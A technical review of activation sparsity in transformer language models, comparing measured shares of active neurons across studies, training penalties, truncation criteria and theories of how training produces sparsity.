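Most language models have moved to activation functions without exact zeros in the several years since the T5 results. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured two exceptions. In a 162-million-parameter Modded-NanoGPT, they recorded the share of zeros in every layer on held-out text every 300 training steps. The share rose quickly from about 50% to 82%, or 180 active neurons per 1,000. Nemotron-H-8B, a released NVIDIA model, averaged 92.73% zeros, or about 73 active neurons per 1,000. Neither model had a training objective that rewarded zeros.

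So a model with exact zeros won't necessarily reach the 97% sparsity of T5-Base. Squaring the ReLU output doesn't directly change the number of active neurons, because zeros stay zero and positive values stay positive. It could change the number indirectly, by changing what the model learns. But Modded-NanoGPT also differs from T5 in its architecture, training task and training procedure, and two measurements aren't enough to separate these effects. Size may explain part of the gap between the two squared-ReLU models, but Nemotron-H also has a different architecture from Modded-NanoGPT. It combines attention and feed-forward layers with Mamba layers, which are another way of passing information between tokens.

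Zhu and colleagues describe the sparsity of Nemotron-H as extremely consistent because the lowest average in any of 256 batches of text was 91.76%, less than one percentage point below the mean. But 8.24% of neurons were active in that batch, about 13% more than the mean of 7.27%. Batch averages are what matter for Zhu and colleagues' goal of storing activations compactly during training, but individual tokens can vary much more than batches do.

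### Fixing the share in advance

Another approach is to design the layer so that only a set share of neurons can be active. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the training recipe of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and sets the target at 1,106 of 13,824 neurons per layer, or 8%.

Picking exactly the 1,106 largest values would require sorting, which is slow on the chips that train language models. With a standard approximate method, training took more than ten times as long. Their replacement, statistical top-k, estimates a cut-off from the mean and standard deviation of the values. Suppose the neurons' scores for one token are $z_1,\dots,z_m$. The cut-off is

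$$\theta=\mathrm{mean}(z)+\mathrm{std}(z)\,Q\!\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the quantile function of the normal distribution. For a share of 8%, $Q(0.92)$ is about 1.41, so a neuron has to score about 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The layer subtracts $\theta$ from every score and sets negative results to zero. It then applies GELU, which maps zero to zero, so the zeros remain exact.

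The scores also predict which neurons will be active, and they take little compute because they depend on only the first 1,024 of the 2,304 numbers in the token's vector. The layer uses the other 1,280 to compute a second factor for each neuron, as in a gated layer, and can skip this step for every neuron that scored below the cut-off.

The method gives exactly the intended share of active neurons, on average, only if the scores follow a normal distribution. Random initial weights produce such scores, but training could change the distribution. You et al. found that throughout training, the distribution stayed roughly normal and close to 8% of neurons were active in each of the 26 layers.

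This 8% is a design choice, so it doesn't measure the same tendency as Nemotron-H's 7.3%. It is still evidence that a model can work with this few active neurons, because the finished model came close to Gemma 2, which has no activation sparsity, on standard benchmarks. The sparse design, combined with a limit on how many earlier tokens each token attends to, cut arithmetic operations per token by a factor of 2.5.

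The results depended on how the layer achieved sparsity. You et al. trained several alternatives for one sixth of the full training schedule. Gemma 2 with ReLU and Gemma 2 with ordinary top-k selection before GELU both predicted text noticeably worse. With squared ReLU, too many neurons stayed active to save enough computation. The top-k version had the same 8% of neurons active as Spark Transformer, and its feed-forward layers differed only in lacking the low-compute predictor. The predictor therefore improved quality as well as speed, which was surprising, including to You et al.

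### A penalty on activity

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, reached much lower counts without fixing them in advance. They trained models with gated ReLU layers of 5,632 neurons, where each activation is $a_i=\max(0,g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$, and added an L1 penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{Tm}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|a^{(l)}_{it}\right|.$$

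$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The rest is the average magnitude of the activations over $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and $m$ neurons, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets the penalty's strength.

An L1 penalty produces exact zeros because, while the first factor, $\max(0,g_i\cdot x)$, is positive, the penalty pushes it down with a force proportional to $|u_i\cdot x|$, however small the factor already is. A penalty on the squared activation would push less as the factor approached zero, and would tend to leave many small positive values. With L1, a neuron stays active on a token only if it reduces the prediction loss there by more than the penalty adds.

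Even with no penalty, Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 911 active neurons out of the 5,632 in a layer, or 16%. (The paper's text describes this as "more than 20% sparsity", but about 84% of activations are zero.) At $\lambda=2\times10^{-5}$, the setting they recommend, the average was 29 neurons, or 0.5%. The table gives results for this model after training on 30 billion tokens of web text, with accuracy averaged over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

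| Version of the 1.5B gated model | Non-zero activations | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 47.1% | 2.240 |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| ReLU, $\lambda=2\times10^{-5}$ | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| Same, with dead neurons reset | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| ReLU, $\lambda=3\times10^{-4}$, introduced late | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

Cetin and colleagues call the effect on benchmark performance negligible, and a drop from 46.4% to 46.2% is too small to mean much. However, cross-entropy rose by 0.042, or about 2%, which suggests a small but real decline in performance. With the penalty, the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 9.9 equally likely options, up from 9.5 without it. For most current models, the fairer comparison is with SiLU, the function that ReLU would replace. The sparse model's accuracy was 0.9 points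 lower than the SiLU model's, and its cross-entropy was 0.057 higher.

Sparsity cannot be pushed much further without losing accuracy. At $\lambda=3\times10^{-5}$, accuracy fell from 46.36% to 44.83%, although the paper's main text reports essentially no drop up to that value. A version without gating showed nearly the same pattern, falling from 46.57% to 46.46% at the recommended setting and to 44.71% at the stronger one. Cetin and colleagues put the start of the decline at about 0.5% active neurons, which is 28 in a layer of this width, so their recommended setting is already at that point. They also trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, which is little by current standards, and it is not known whether longer training would widen or close the gap.

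As a side effect, the penalty left over 30% of neurons dead, meaning they were not active once in a training step of about a million tokens. When a neuron's first factor is zero, ReLU passes no training signal back to its input weights, so a neuron that is inactive on every token gets no signal to revive it. But dead neurons don't account for the low count. When Cetin and colleagues repeatedly moved the input weights of dead neurons towards new random values, almost none remained dead, and the average active count was still 29.

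The timing of the penalty mattered more. The model in the table's last row trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then for another 5,000 as the coefficient gradually rose. It ended with 108 active neurons, although the final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one. When the penalty was present from the start, the count settled within about 1,000 steps. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned to spread its computation over many neurons is hard to push back to a few.

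Larger models had even fewer active neurons at the same coefficient, with an average of 39 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 24 in the 2-billion-parameter one. All the models had 5,632 neurons per layer and differed in depth, from 8 layers to 38, so this agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that deeper models are sparser. The formula averages over layers, which makes the weight on any single activation almost five times smaller with 38 layers than with 8, so a heavier penalty on each neuron does not explain the difference. The deeper models also trained on four times as much text, which may have contributed.

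### The counts side by side

For every count in the table, a neuron is active if its value is above zero. In the gated models, that value is the factor that passes through the ReLU.

| Source | Model | Activation | Width | Text | Share active | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | T5-Large, fine-tuned | ReLU | 4,096 | task data | under 5% for 90% of inputs | under 205 |
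| Zhang and colleagues | T5-XLarge, fine-tuned | ReLU | 16,384 | task data | under 3% for 80% of inputs | under 492 |
| Li and colleagues | T5-Base, untrained | ReLU | 3,072 | C4 | about 50% | about 1,536 |
| Li and colleagues | T5-Base, trained | ReLU | 3,072 | C4 | 2.7% | 83 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Modded-NanoGPT, 162M | squared ReLU | – | validation text | 18% | 180 per 1,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nemotron-H-8B | squared ReLU | – | 256 evaluation batches | 7.3% | 73 per 1,000 |
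| You and colleagues | Spark Transformer, 2B | top-k, then GELU | 13,824 | Gemma 2 training data | 8%, by design | 1,106 |
| Cetin and colleagues | 1.5B, no penalty | gated ReLU | 5,632 | FineWeb | 16% | 911 |
| Cetin and colleagues | 1.5B, L1 penalty | gated ReLU | 5,632 | FineWeb | 0.5% | 29 |

The unpenalised gated model has about six times T5-Base's share of active neurons and eleven times its count, although both models use ReLU and neither training objective favours zeros. The often-quoted figure of 3% therefore describes T5 and is a poor default for ReLU networks in general. Gating may explain the difference, because the second factor can make a neuron's output small even when the first is positive, so the first doesn't have to be zero as often. This is only a conjecture, because the two models also differ in task, data and training method.

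### Which layers are densest

The studies disagree about which layers have the most active neurons. In Li and colleagues' T5 and Vision Transformer models, the first few and last few layers tended to be denser than those in the middle. But in Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model with the recommended penalty, the first two of 28 layers were the least active, and the number of active neurons peaked at around layer 6.

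The penalty didn't cause this disagreement, because the first few layers were also the least active in the model trained without a penalty, where activity peaked at around layer 13. With the strongest penalty, $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the first layer was again the least active, but activity peaked at both around the second layer and the last.

Cetin and colleagues point out that the peak in the early-middle layers fits other work that locates much of a language model's reasoning and recall of knowledge at those depths. This match is weak evidence that the peak reflects those functions, because changing the penalty moved the peak from layer 13 to layer 6 and then split it in two, and recall of knowledge is unlikely to have moved with it. There seems to be no general rule about which layers are densest, and a count from one layer is a poor guide to the rest of the model. Spark Transformer has about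 the same density in every layer, but only because its designers gave every layer the same target.

### Small activations and uneven averages

A count gives every positive activation the same weight. Suppose 83 neurons are active on a token, one with an activation of 10 and the others with 0.01 each. The first supplies 92% of the total magnitude. If all 83 had an activation of 1, the count would be the same, but each neuron would supply an equal share of the magnitude. For the same inputs, squared ReLU increases the ratios between unequal positive activations without changing the count. Inputs of 0.1 and 2 give activations in a ratio of 1 to 20 under ReLU and 1 to 400 under squared ReLU.

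Some evidence suggests that models can work without many of the neurons counted as active. Li and colleagues trained T5 models that kept only the 64 largest activations in each layer, and these came close to the accuracy of ordinary T5. The densest layer in ordinary T5-Base has 369 active neurons on average. But the restricted models had adapted to the limit during training, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary T5-Base could lose 300 of those neurons without harm.

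Averages also don't show which neurons fire. Cetin and colleagues' model has dead neurons, so not all 5,632 can contribute to the average of 29 active per token. That average could still come from the same 29 firing on every token, several thousand each firing only rarely, or anything in between.

Some tokens can activate many neurons even when the average count is low. At the strongest penalty, Cetin and colleagues' model averaged less than one active neuron per layer, yet a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred. If one token in a thousand activated 500 neurons and the others activated none, the average would be 0.5.

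## Estimating sparsity in models without exact zeros

In a SwiGLU layer, almost every neuron has a non-zero activation on every token, so counting zeros would give a sparsity of about 0% for most current models. Some researchers instead replace the smooth nonlinearity with ReLU, retrain the model until its performance recovers, and then count zeros, which measures the sparsity of the modified model rather than the original. Others keep the original model, set its smallest activations to zero, and measure how much worse it performs. This gives the share of activations that the model can do without, which may differ from the share that are inactive.

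### Replacing the activation function with ReLU

In 2023, Mirzadeh and colleagues took two open models, Falcon 7B and the original Llama 7B, and replaced the GELU in Falcon and the SiLU in Llama's gated layers with ReLU. They then trained each model on another 30 billion tokens of web text. Accuracy here is the average over nine benchmarks of reasoning, reading and general knowledge.

| Model | Activation function | Zero activations | Accuracy |
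|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | GELU | 1% | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, converted | ReLU | 94% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B, original | gated SiLU | 0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, converted | gated ReLU | 62% | 67.1% |

Both models lost a little accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that part of the loss came from the short retraining rather than from ReLU itself.

The difference between 94% and 62% comes from the original models' pre-activations, the dot products that enter the nonlinearity. Their distribution hardly changed during retraining, and ReLU zeroes every negative pre-activation, so the sparsity after conversion was close to the share that had been negative beforehand. The 62% is therefore a rough estimate of how often Llama's gates were negative, but not of how often its neurons contributed little. SiLU preserves part of a negative value, and multiplying that by the neuron's second factor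 can give a large result.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried moving the cut-off from 0 to 1, using $\max(0,z-1)$ in place of $\max(0,z)$, because many of Llama's pre-activations lay just above zero. They estimated that this would zero about 95% of activations. After retraining, the model was about as accurate as with ordinary ReLU. The same pretrained model can therefore have very different sparsities after retraining, depending on the activation function used.

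Liu and colleagues, writing in 2026, count the cost of retraining as a drawback of this approach. Their own method, Prox, changes no weights.

### Truncation and the 99% criterion

Szatkowski and colleagues truncate activations in unmodified models. For each token, they apply the top-p rule, with the same $p$ in every layer, and set the activations it doesn't select to zero. They repeat this for a range of $p$, measuring the average share of zeros and the truncated model's accuracy on the nine benchmarks from Mirzadeh and colleagues' study. As $p$ falls, sparsity rises and accuracy eventually drops.

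The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For example, a model that normally scores 70% must still score at least 69.3%. The standard is fairly strict, and the two converted models above would fail it, since Falcon kept 97.6% of its accuracy and Llama kept 98.1%.

A gated layer has four vectors that can be truncated. The first is the input $x$, whose entries aren't neurons. The gate and up-projection vectors hold the two factors of each neuron's activation, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)$ and $u_i\cdot x$ (some models use GELU instead of SiLU), and the intermediate vector holds their product, $a_i$. Szatkowski and colleagues truncated each vector separately in pretrained Gemma 3 (Google), Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (Meta), and Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) models. The last column below gives the number of neurons left per layer at the intermediate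 vector's critical sparsity, to the nearest hundred.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Input | Up-projection | Gate | Intermediate | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 28.5% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 50.2% | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 34.6% | 39.7% | 28.5% | 58.6% | 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 43.0% | 42.0% | 42.1% | 69.5% | 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 50.8% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 74.1% | 5,600 |
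| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 28.1% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 44.4% | 4,600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 35.9% | 37.1% | 25.5% | 49.6% | 4,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 37.3% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 51.9% | 6,900 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 42.0% | 29.2% | 17.2% | 46.5% | 2,600 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 40.1% | 35.5% | 25.9% | 50.5% | 4,400 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11,008 | 39.4% | 43.5% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 3,200 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18,944 | 47.9% | 43.1% | 37.3% | 61.0% | 7,400 |
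| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13,824 | 47.4% | 52.3% | 48.0% | 71.7% | 3,900 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27,648 | 54.1% | 52.5% | 40.2% | 65.7% | 9,500 |

In every model, the intermediate vector tolerates the most truncation. Zeroing a neuron's gate or up-projection value also zeroes its activation, but ranking neurons by only one of these values can select the wrong ones to drop. For example, a neuron with a gate value of 0.2 and an up-projection value of 10 has an activation of 2, while a neuron with values of 1 and 0.5 has an activation of 0.5. Ranking by gate value would drop the first neuron before the second, even though its activation is larger.

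The gate generally tolerates no more truncation than the raw input does, although researchers often look for sparsity there because the gate's nonlinearity shrinks negative values towards zero. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that gates may tolerate more truncation than inputs in models above about 30 billion parameters, but their own results are mixed. The gate tolerates slightly more than the input in Gemma 3 27B and much less in Qwen 2.5 32B.

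Even the sparsest model in the table keeps 26% of its neurons, more than the 3% to 18% active in most ReLU networks. Gated models aren't necessarily denser, though, because removing a ReLU network's zeros doesn't change its output, and removing many of its small positive activations might also have little effect.

### Model size and further training

Larger models generally have a higher critical sparsity. In Gemma 3 it rises steadily from 50% to 74% between 1 and 27 billion parameters. In Llama it rises from 44% to 52%. The number of neurons kept in Gemma rises from 3,400 to 5,600, so the larger model uses more neurons but a smaller share of its total. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they widened T5.

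Qwen 2.5 doesn't follow this pattern, with its 3-billion-parameter model at 71% and its 7-billion one at 61%. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute such irregularities to the uneven way Qwen models grow in depth and width. Depth may be relevant, since the 3-billion model has 36 layers and the 7-billion one has 28, and deeper T5 models were also sparser. But the 32-billion model, the deepest of the family with 64 layers, has a lower critical sparsity than the 14-billion one, which has 48.

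Effective rank, which is measured without truncation, also points to a trend with model size. It is roughly the number of independent directions over which a set of activation vectors is spread. As a share of the vectors' dimension, it fell consistently as model size increased in Gemma and Llama. It is only loosely connected to sparsity, though, because gate vectors had about the same effective rank as intermediate vectors but tolerated much less truncation.

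Further training can change the result even when the architecture stays the same. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the critical sparsity of intermediate activations rose from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and from 52% to 62% in Llama 3.1 8B. But it fell in four of the six Qwen 2.5 models, including a drop from 71% to 60% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences as consistent across architectures, which their Qwen figures don't support.

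### How far the result depends on the benchmark

Critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks within the same model. It tended to be higher on tasks where the model scored higher, although not reliably. The clearest example is LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in many positions at once over a series of steps. Its critical sparsity for intermediate activations was 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 51% on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. A cut-off tuned on PIQA could therefore substantially reduce performance on WinoGrande.

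LLaDA's average over ten benchmarks was 68%, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52% on a different set of tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that diffusion models tolerate considerably more truncation, and suggest that a model trained to remove noise is less affected by the noise that truncation adds. However, LLaDA had only a slight advantage on three tasks where they compared the models directly, so most of the 16-point gap could come from the choice of benchmarks.

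On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, about 80% of LLaDA's activations could be zeroed at every diffusion step, though the share fell slightly towards the end. However, the overlap between the neurons above the cut-off and those kept at the first step fell quickly during generation, so a system could not choose the neurons once and reuse them throughout.

Critical sparsity varied less across tasks in mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, the average critical sparsity within experts was similar to that of ordinary models and nearly the same for every task. Some experts tolerated far more truncation than the average.

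A benchmark score can also fall for reasons other than lost knowledge. When Szatkowski and colleagues truncated activations in a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the model wrote longer answers on a general-knowledge test and hit the output length limit, which lowered its score. Its critical sparsity would probably have been higher with a higher limit.

The 99% criterion also leaves a narrow margin on a single task. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly can lose only seven correct answers and still meet the criterion, while chance variation in such a score is about 14 answers. Testing the original and sparsified models on the same questions reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The criterion is uninformative when a model scores near chance. A model that only guesses would keep its score after losing every neuron, so its critical sparsity would be about 100%.

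### How much recent methods remove

Szatkowski and colleagues describe their values as a lower bound, because a rule fitted to each layer might remove more. Results from Prox support this. Liu and colleagues first ran an idealised test in which they computed every activation, kept the 30% of neurons with the largest magnitudes in each layer, and dropped the rest. In most of their models, perplexity rose by less than 3%. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain.)

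The practical version of Prox roughly estimates the activations using low-precision copies of the weights and part of the input, because computing every activation exactly would use up most of the saving. It then ranks the neurons by these estimates and computes the chosen ones exactly. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the estimated and exact rankings agreed on about 82% of the neurons to keep.

Prox's headline sparsity is the share of computation saved, which is lower than the share of neurons skipped because the estimate has a cost. If $s_1$ is the share of input entries that the estimate ignores and $s_2$ the share of neurons skipped, the saving is

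$$e=s_2-\tfrac{2}{9}(1-s_1).$$

Liu and colleagues' rule for choosing $s_1$ and $s_2$ gives the targets below. Scores are averages over ten models and six benchmarks.

| Computation saved | Input entries ignored | Neurons skipped | Average score | Models keeping 99% of their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0% | 71.6 | – |
| 40% | 0% | 62% | 71.1 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 70% | 69.9 | 2 of 10 |
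| 60% | 55% | 70% | 68.8 | 1 of 10 |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 65.2 | 0 of 10 |

By the 99% standard, most of these models can skip about 62% of their neurons but not 70%. Llama 3 8B kept its full score of 70.1 with about 70% of neurons skipped (the 50% setting), whereas Szatkowski and colleagues put the closely related Llama 3.1 8B at 52%. The studies used different benchmarks and selection rules. Liu and colleagues also left the prompt untruncated on tasks where the model generates its answer, which made their test easier.

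The 50% and 60% settings skip the same share of neurons, but the 60% setting uses less of the input to choose them and does worse. So the loss depends on both which neurons a method skips and how many. An older method, CATS, ranks neurons by their gate values alone. With 75% of neurons skipped, CATS reduced Llama 3 8B's score from 70.1 to 44.1, while Prox reached 63.4 with 77% skipped.

*ActTail* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) truncates more of the model by keeping only the largest entries in the inputs to every weight matrix, including those in attention. It uses a statistic of each matrix to set how many entries to keep. Only one of the seven matrices in a block takes the neurons' activations as its input, so ActTail's sparsity is not a count of neurons. The figures are perplexities on a standard Wikipedia dataset.

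| Model | Untruncated | 60% sparsity | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.11 | 5.86 | 8.09 | 28.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.25 | 17.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.91 | 5.57 | 7.70 | 21.63 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.36 | 8.42 | 11.40 | 56.21 |

At 60% sparsity, perplexity is 12% to 15% higher than in the untruncated model, and at 80% it is about four to eight times as high. The abstract of *ActTail* reports a 21.8% reduction in perplexity on Llama 2 7B at 80% sparsity, measured against a method that truncates every matrix equally, which had a perplexity of 36.37. Performance starts to degrade at lower sparsity than it does for Prox. This would be expected if other vectors tolerate less truncation than the intermediate one, as Szatkowski and colleagues found, but the models and the measure of loss also differ.

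### Whether removable neurons are inactive

A model with a critical sparsity of 70% can tolerate the removal of the smallest 70% of its activations, but the distribution of activations suggests that many of those neurons are still weakly active on a typical token. Liu and colleagues found that intermediate activations roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. In an exact Laplace distribution, removing the smallest 70% of values removes only 12% of the sum of squares, but 34% of the total magnitude, spread thinly over many neurons.

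How much this changes the layer's output depends on the neurons' output vectors. If truncation removes a set $R$ of neurons, the output changes by the sum of their contributions $a_i v_i$, and the squared length of that change is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in R}a_i v_i\Big\|^2=\sum_{i\in R}a_i^2\|v_i\|^2+\sum_{\substack{i,j\in R\\ i\ne j}}a_i a_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Suppose 1,000 removed neurons each contribute a vector of length 0.01. If all the vectors point the same way, the output changes by a vector of length 10. If they are perpendicular to one another, the length is about 0.32. If they form pairs that point in opposite directions, the change is zero. The activations have the same magnitudes in all three cases, so any cut-off based on magnitude would remove the same neurons in each.

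Two strongly active neurons can also make opposite contributions that cancel, so removing both could leave the output unchanged, even though top-p would keep them. Critical sparsity is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of inactive neurons. It can be too high because the model can still perform well without some neurons that contribute to the output, or too low because top-p keeps neurons whose contributions cancel.

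Errors can also build up from layer to layer. In one test, Liu and colleagues passed rough estimates of the chosen activations to the rest of the network instead of computing them exactly. At the 70% setting, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 68.6 to 44.3. They chose the neurons in each layer by the same procedure, so the extra drop came from inaccurate values.

#### Negative pre-activations and grammar

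A few neurons can matter a great deal even in a range of pre-activations that looks inactive. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were distributed least like a normal curve. They set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero and left positive ones unchanged, as ReLU would. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which all have SwiGLU layers.

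The models became noticeably worse at grammar. Kong and colleagues tested this by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ in one detail, such as subject-verb agreement. Applying the same change to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. To raise perplexity as much as the original intervention, they had to alter about 20% of the most ordinary neurons in Qwen, 35% to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Even then, grammar scores hardly changed.

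One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, illustrates how negative values can carry information. It separated similar inputs, mostly at function words such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most strongly, both pre-activations were negative but unequal. GELU preserves some of that difference, while ReLU removes it by setting both values to zero. Kong and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why it is hard to recover a model's full performance after converting it to ReLU.

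The early layers were the most sensitive. When Kong and colleagues changed only the first four layers of Llama, the error rate rose by 20% on sentences with words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context. Extending the change to later layers increased errors further.

Two interventions in this experiment had the same effect on perplexity but very different effects on grammar, which is a serious problem for any method that judges truncation by a single score. None of Szatkowski and colleagues' nine benchmarks is a dedicated test of grammar. The experiment doesn't show that the smallest activations carry grammar, because it removed negative values regardless of size, and in a gated layer some of them may have belonged to large activations. The controls also didn't match how much the intervention changed each neuron's value.

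#### Small circuits for single tasks

A narrow task can depend on very few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Their main task was choosing between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They estimated how much each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B affected the choice, kept those with the largest estimated effects, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over a set of examples. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

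The model's 32 layers contain 458,752 feed-forward neurons. At the critical sparsity Szatkowski and colleagues found for this model, about 220,000 of them remain active on each token. That is about a thousand times the figure for choosing between two verb forms in simple template sentences, because the nine varied benchmarks used for the larger figure require far more of the model.

The replacement also disrupts the network less than truncation does, because it sets each neuron outside the circuit to its average activation instead of zero. This removes only the variation between sentences. A neuron could therefore be strongly active on every test sentence and still fall outside the circuit, provided it was about equally active for singular and plural subjects.

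## Training experiments and theory on where sparsity comes from

Training usually cuts the share of active neurons in a ReLU layer from about half to far less, even when nothing in the training objective rewards zero activations. Possible causes include the labels, the structure of natural images and text, and large models having more capacity than they need to fit their data. Researchers can test each of these by removing it and training again. The training process itself, meaning how gradients and random noise move the weights, could also be a cause. It can't be removed, so the evidence for it comes from theory and from changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the architecture.

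### Random labels, random images and fresh data

In 2023, Li and colleagues ran three such tests on the 12-layer Vision Transformer with ReLU. They trained it on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and compared the share of active neurons with the share in the ordinary model.

| Training data | What the change removes | Share active | Compared with the ordinary model |
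|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, random labels | meaningful labels | under 10% in every layer | first five layers sparser, last seven denser |
| Images of random pixels | structure in the images | under 10% in every layer | first four layers sparser, last few denser |
| Random images and labels, never repeated | any chance of fitting the data | about 10% to 20% in layers five to eight | first four layers sparser, middle layers denser |

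Every layer still ended with far fewer than 50% of its neurons active, so sparsity doesn't require meaningful labels, natural images or the ability to fit the data. All three affect how sparse each layer becomes, though not always in the expected direction. When Li and colleagues randomised only 50% or 70% of the labels, the share of active neurons fell.

The fresh-data result does not quite fit the idea that training simply suppresses useless activity. The labels are unrelated to the images and no example repeats, so the model can do no better than ignore the images, and its neurons can only add noise to its predictions. If that idea were right, this model should be one of the sparsest, but its middle layers were denser than usual. Learning from real data probably accounts for part of the sparsity in those layers.

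Li and colleagues also trained two-layer networks, with 32 to 131,072 neurons, on small images of handwritten digits and on random data. With fresh random data, almost no neurons were active. With a fixed set of random data, the share of active neurons was low in networks too small to fit the data, peaked at about the size where fitting became possible, and then fell. On the digits, which every network could fit, the share fell as width increased. Spare capacity may therefore help explain why larger networks are sparser on small datasets. It is a less likely explanation for T5, which trained on far more text than it could memorise.

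### Why early gradients push activations down

Li and colleagues suggested that the training process causes sparsity. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. If the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's pre-activation is positive, lowering the pre-activation reduces the loss. They proved that when a network's output weights are random, as at the start of training, this gradient is positive on average for every active neuron in the last hidden layer.

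The case of squared error is the simplest. Let $p_j$ be the pre-activation of neuron $j$, $a_j=\max(0,p_j)$ its activation, $f=\sum_j a_jv_j$ the network's output and $y$ the target. The loss is $\ell=\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2$. For an active neuron $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}=(f-y)\cdot v_i=a_i\|v_i\|^2+\sum_{j\ne i}a_j\,(v_j\cdot v_i)-y\cdot v_i.$$

The middle term averages to zero over the random output weights because the output vectors of different neurons are uncorrelated. The term $y\cdot v_i$ also averages to zero, because the weights have mean zero and don't yet depend on the target. Only $a_i\|v_i\|^2$ remains, and its average is positive.

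Suppose a single neuron has an activation of 2, its output weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is 3. With a weight of 1, the output is 2 and the gradient is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1, so training raises the activation. With a weight of −1, the output is −2 and the gradient is (−2 − 3) × (−1) = 5, so training lowers it. The average gradient is 2, so training lowers the activation on average, because the gradient is larger when the output points away from the target.

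The proof for cross-entropy relies on a similar asymmetry. With this loss, the output error for each option is its predicted probability minus its target. An active neuron raises the probability of options to which it has positive weights and lowers that of the others, so the positive weights contribute more to the average. The proof also assumes that all the output weights are independent of one another.

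Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) raise two objections to this result in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*. First, the result covers only the last hidden layer, while all 24 feed-forward layers of T5-Base become sparse. Second, it holds only before the first update, because the output weights start to depend on the targets after that.

The proof also gives only the direction of the push. With squared error, the push is proportional to the activation, so on its own it would leave small positive values rather than zeros, as a penalty on squared activations would. But a neuron uses the same input weights on every token, so lowering its pre-activation on tokens where it is strongly active may also lower it on similar tokens where it is barely active, in some cases to below zero. ReLU passes no gradient back from tokens where the neuron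 is silent, so those tokens don't push the pre-activation back up.

Two of Li and colleagues' other experiments fit this account. In the first, the mean pre-activation in BERT was zero at the start of training and soon became negative. The same happened with GELU and sigmoid, but not with tanh, which produced no sparsity. This makes sense if training favours small outputs, because a very negative pre-activation gives an output near zero under the other functions but near −1 under tanh. In the second, adding a penalty on the L2 norm of the activations to a Vision Transformer reduced the share of active neurons from 5.67% to 3.08% at the strongest setting. So general pressure towards smaller activations can produce more exact zeros in practice.

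### Noise and large steps

Another theory covers all of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisy. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue that this noise, together with large steps, leads a network to learn sparse features.

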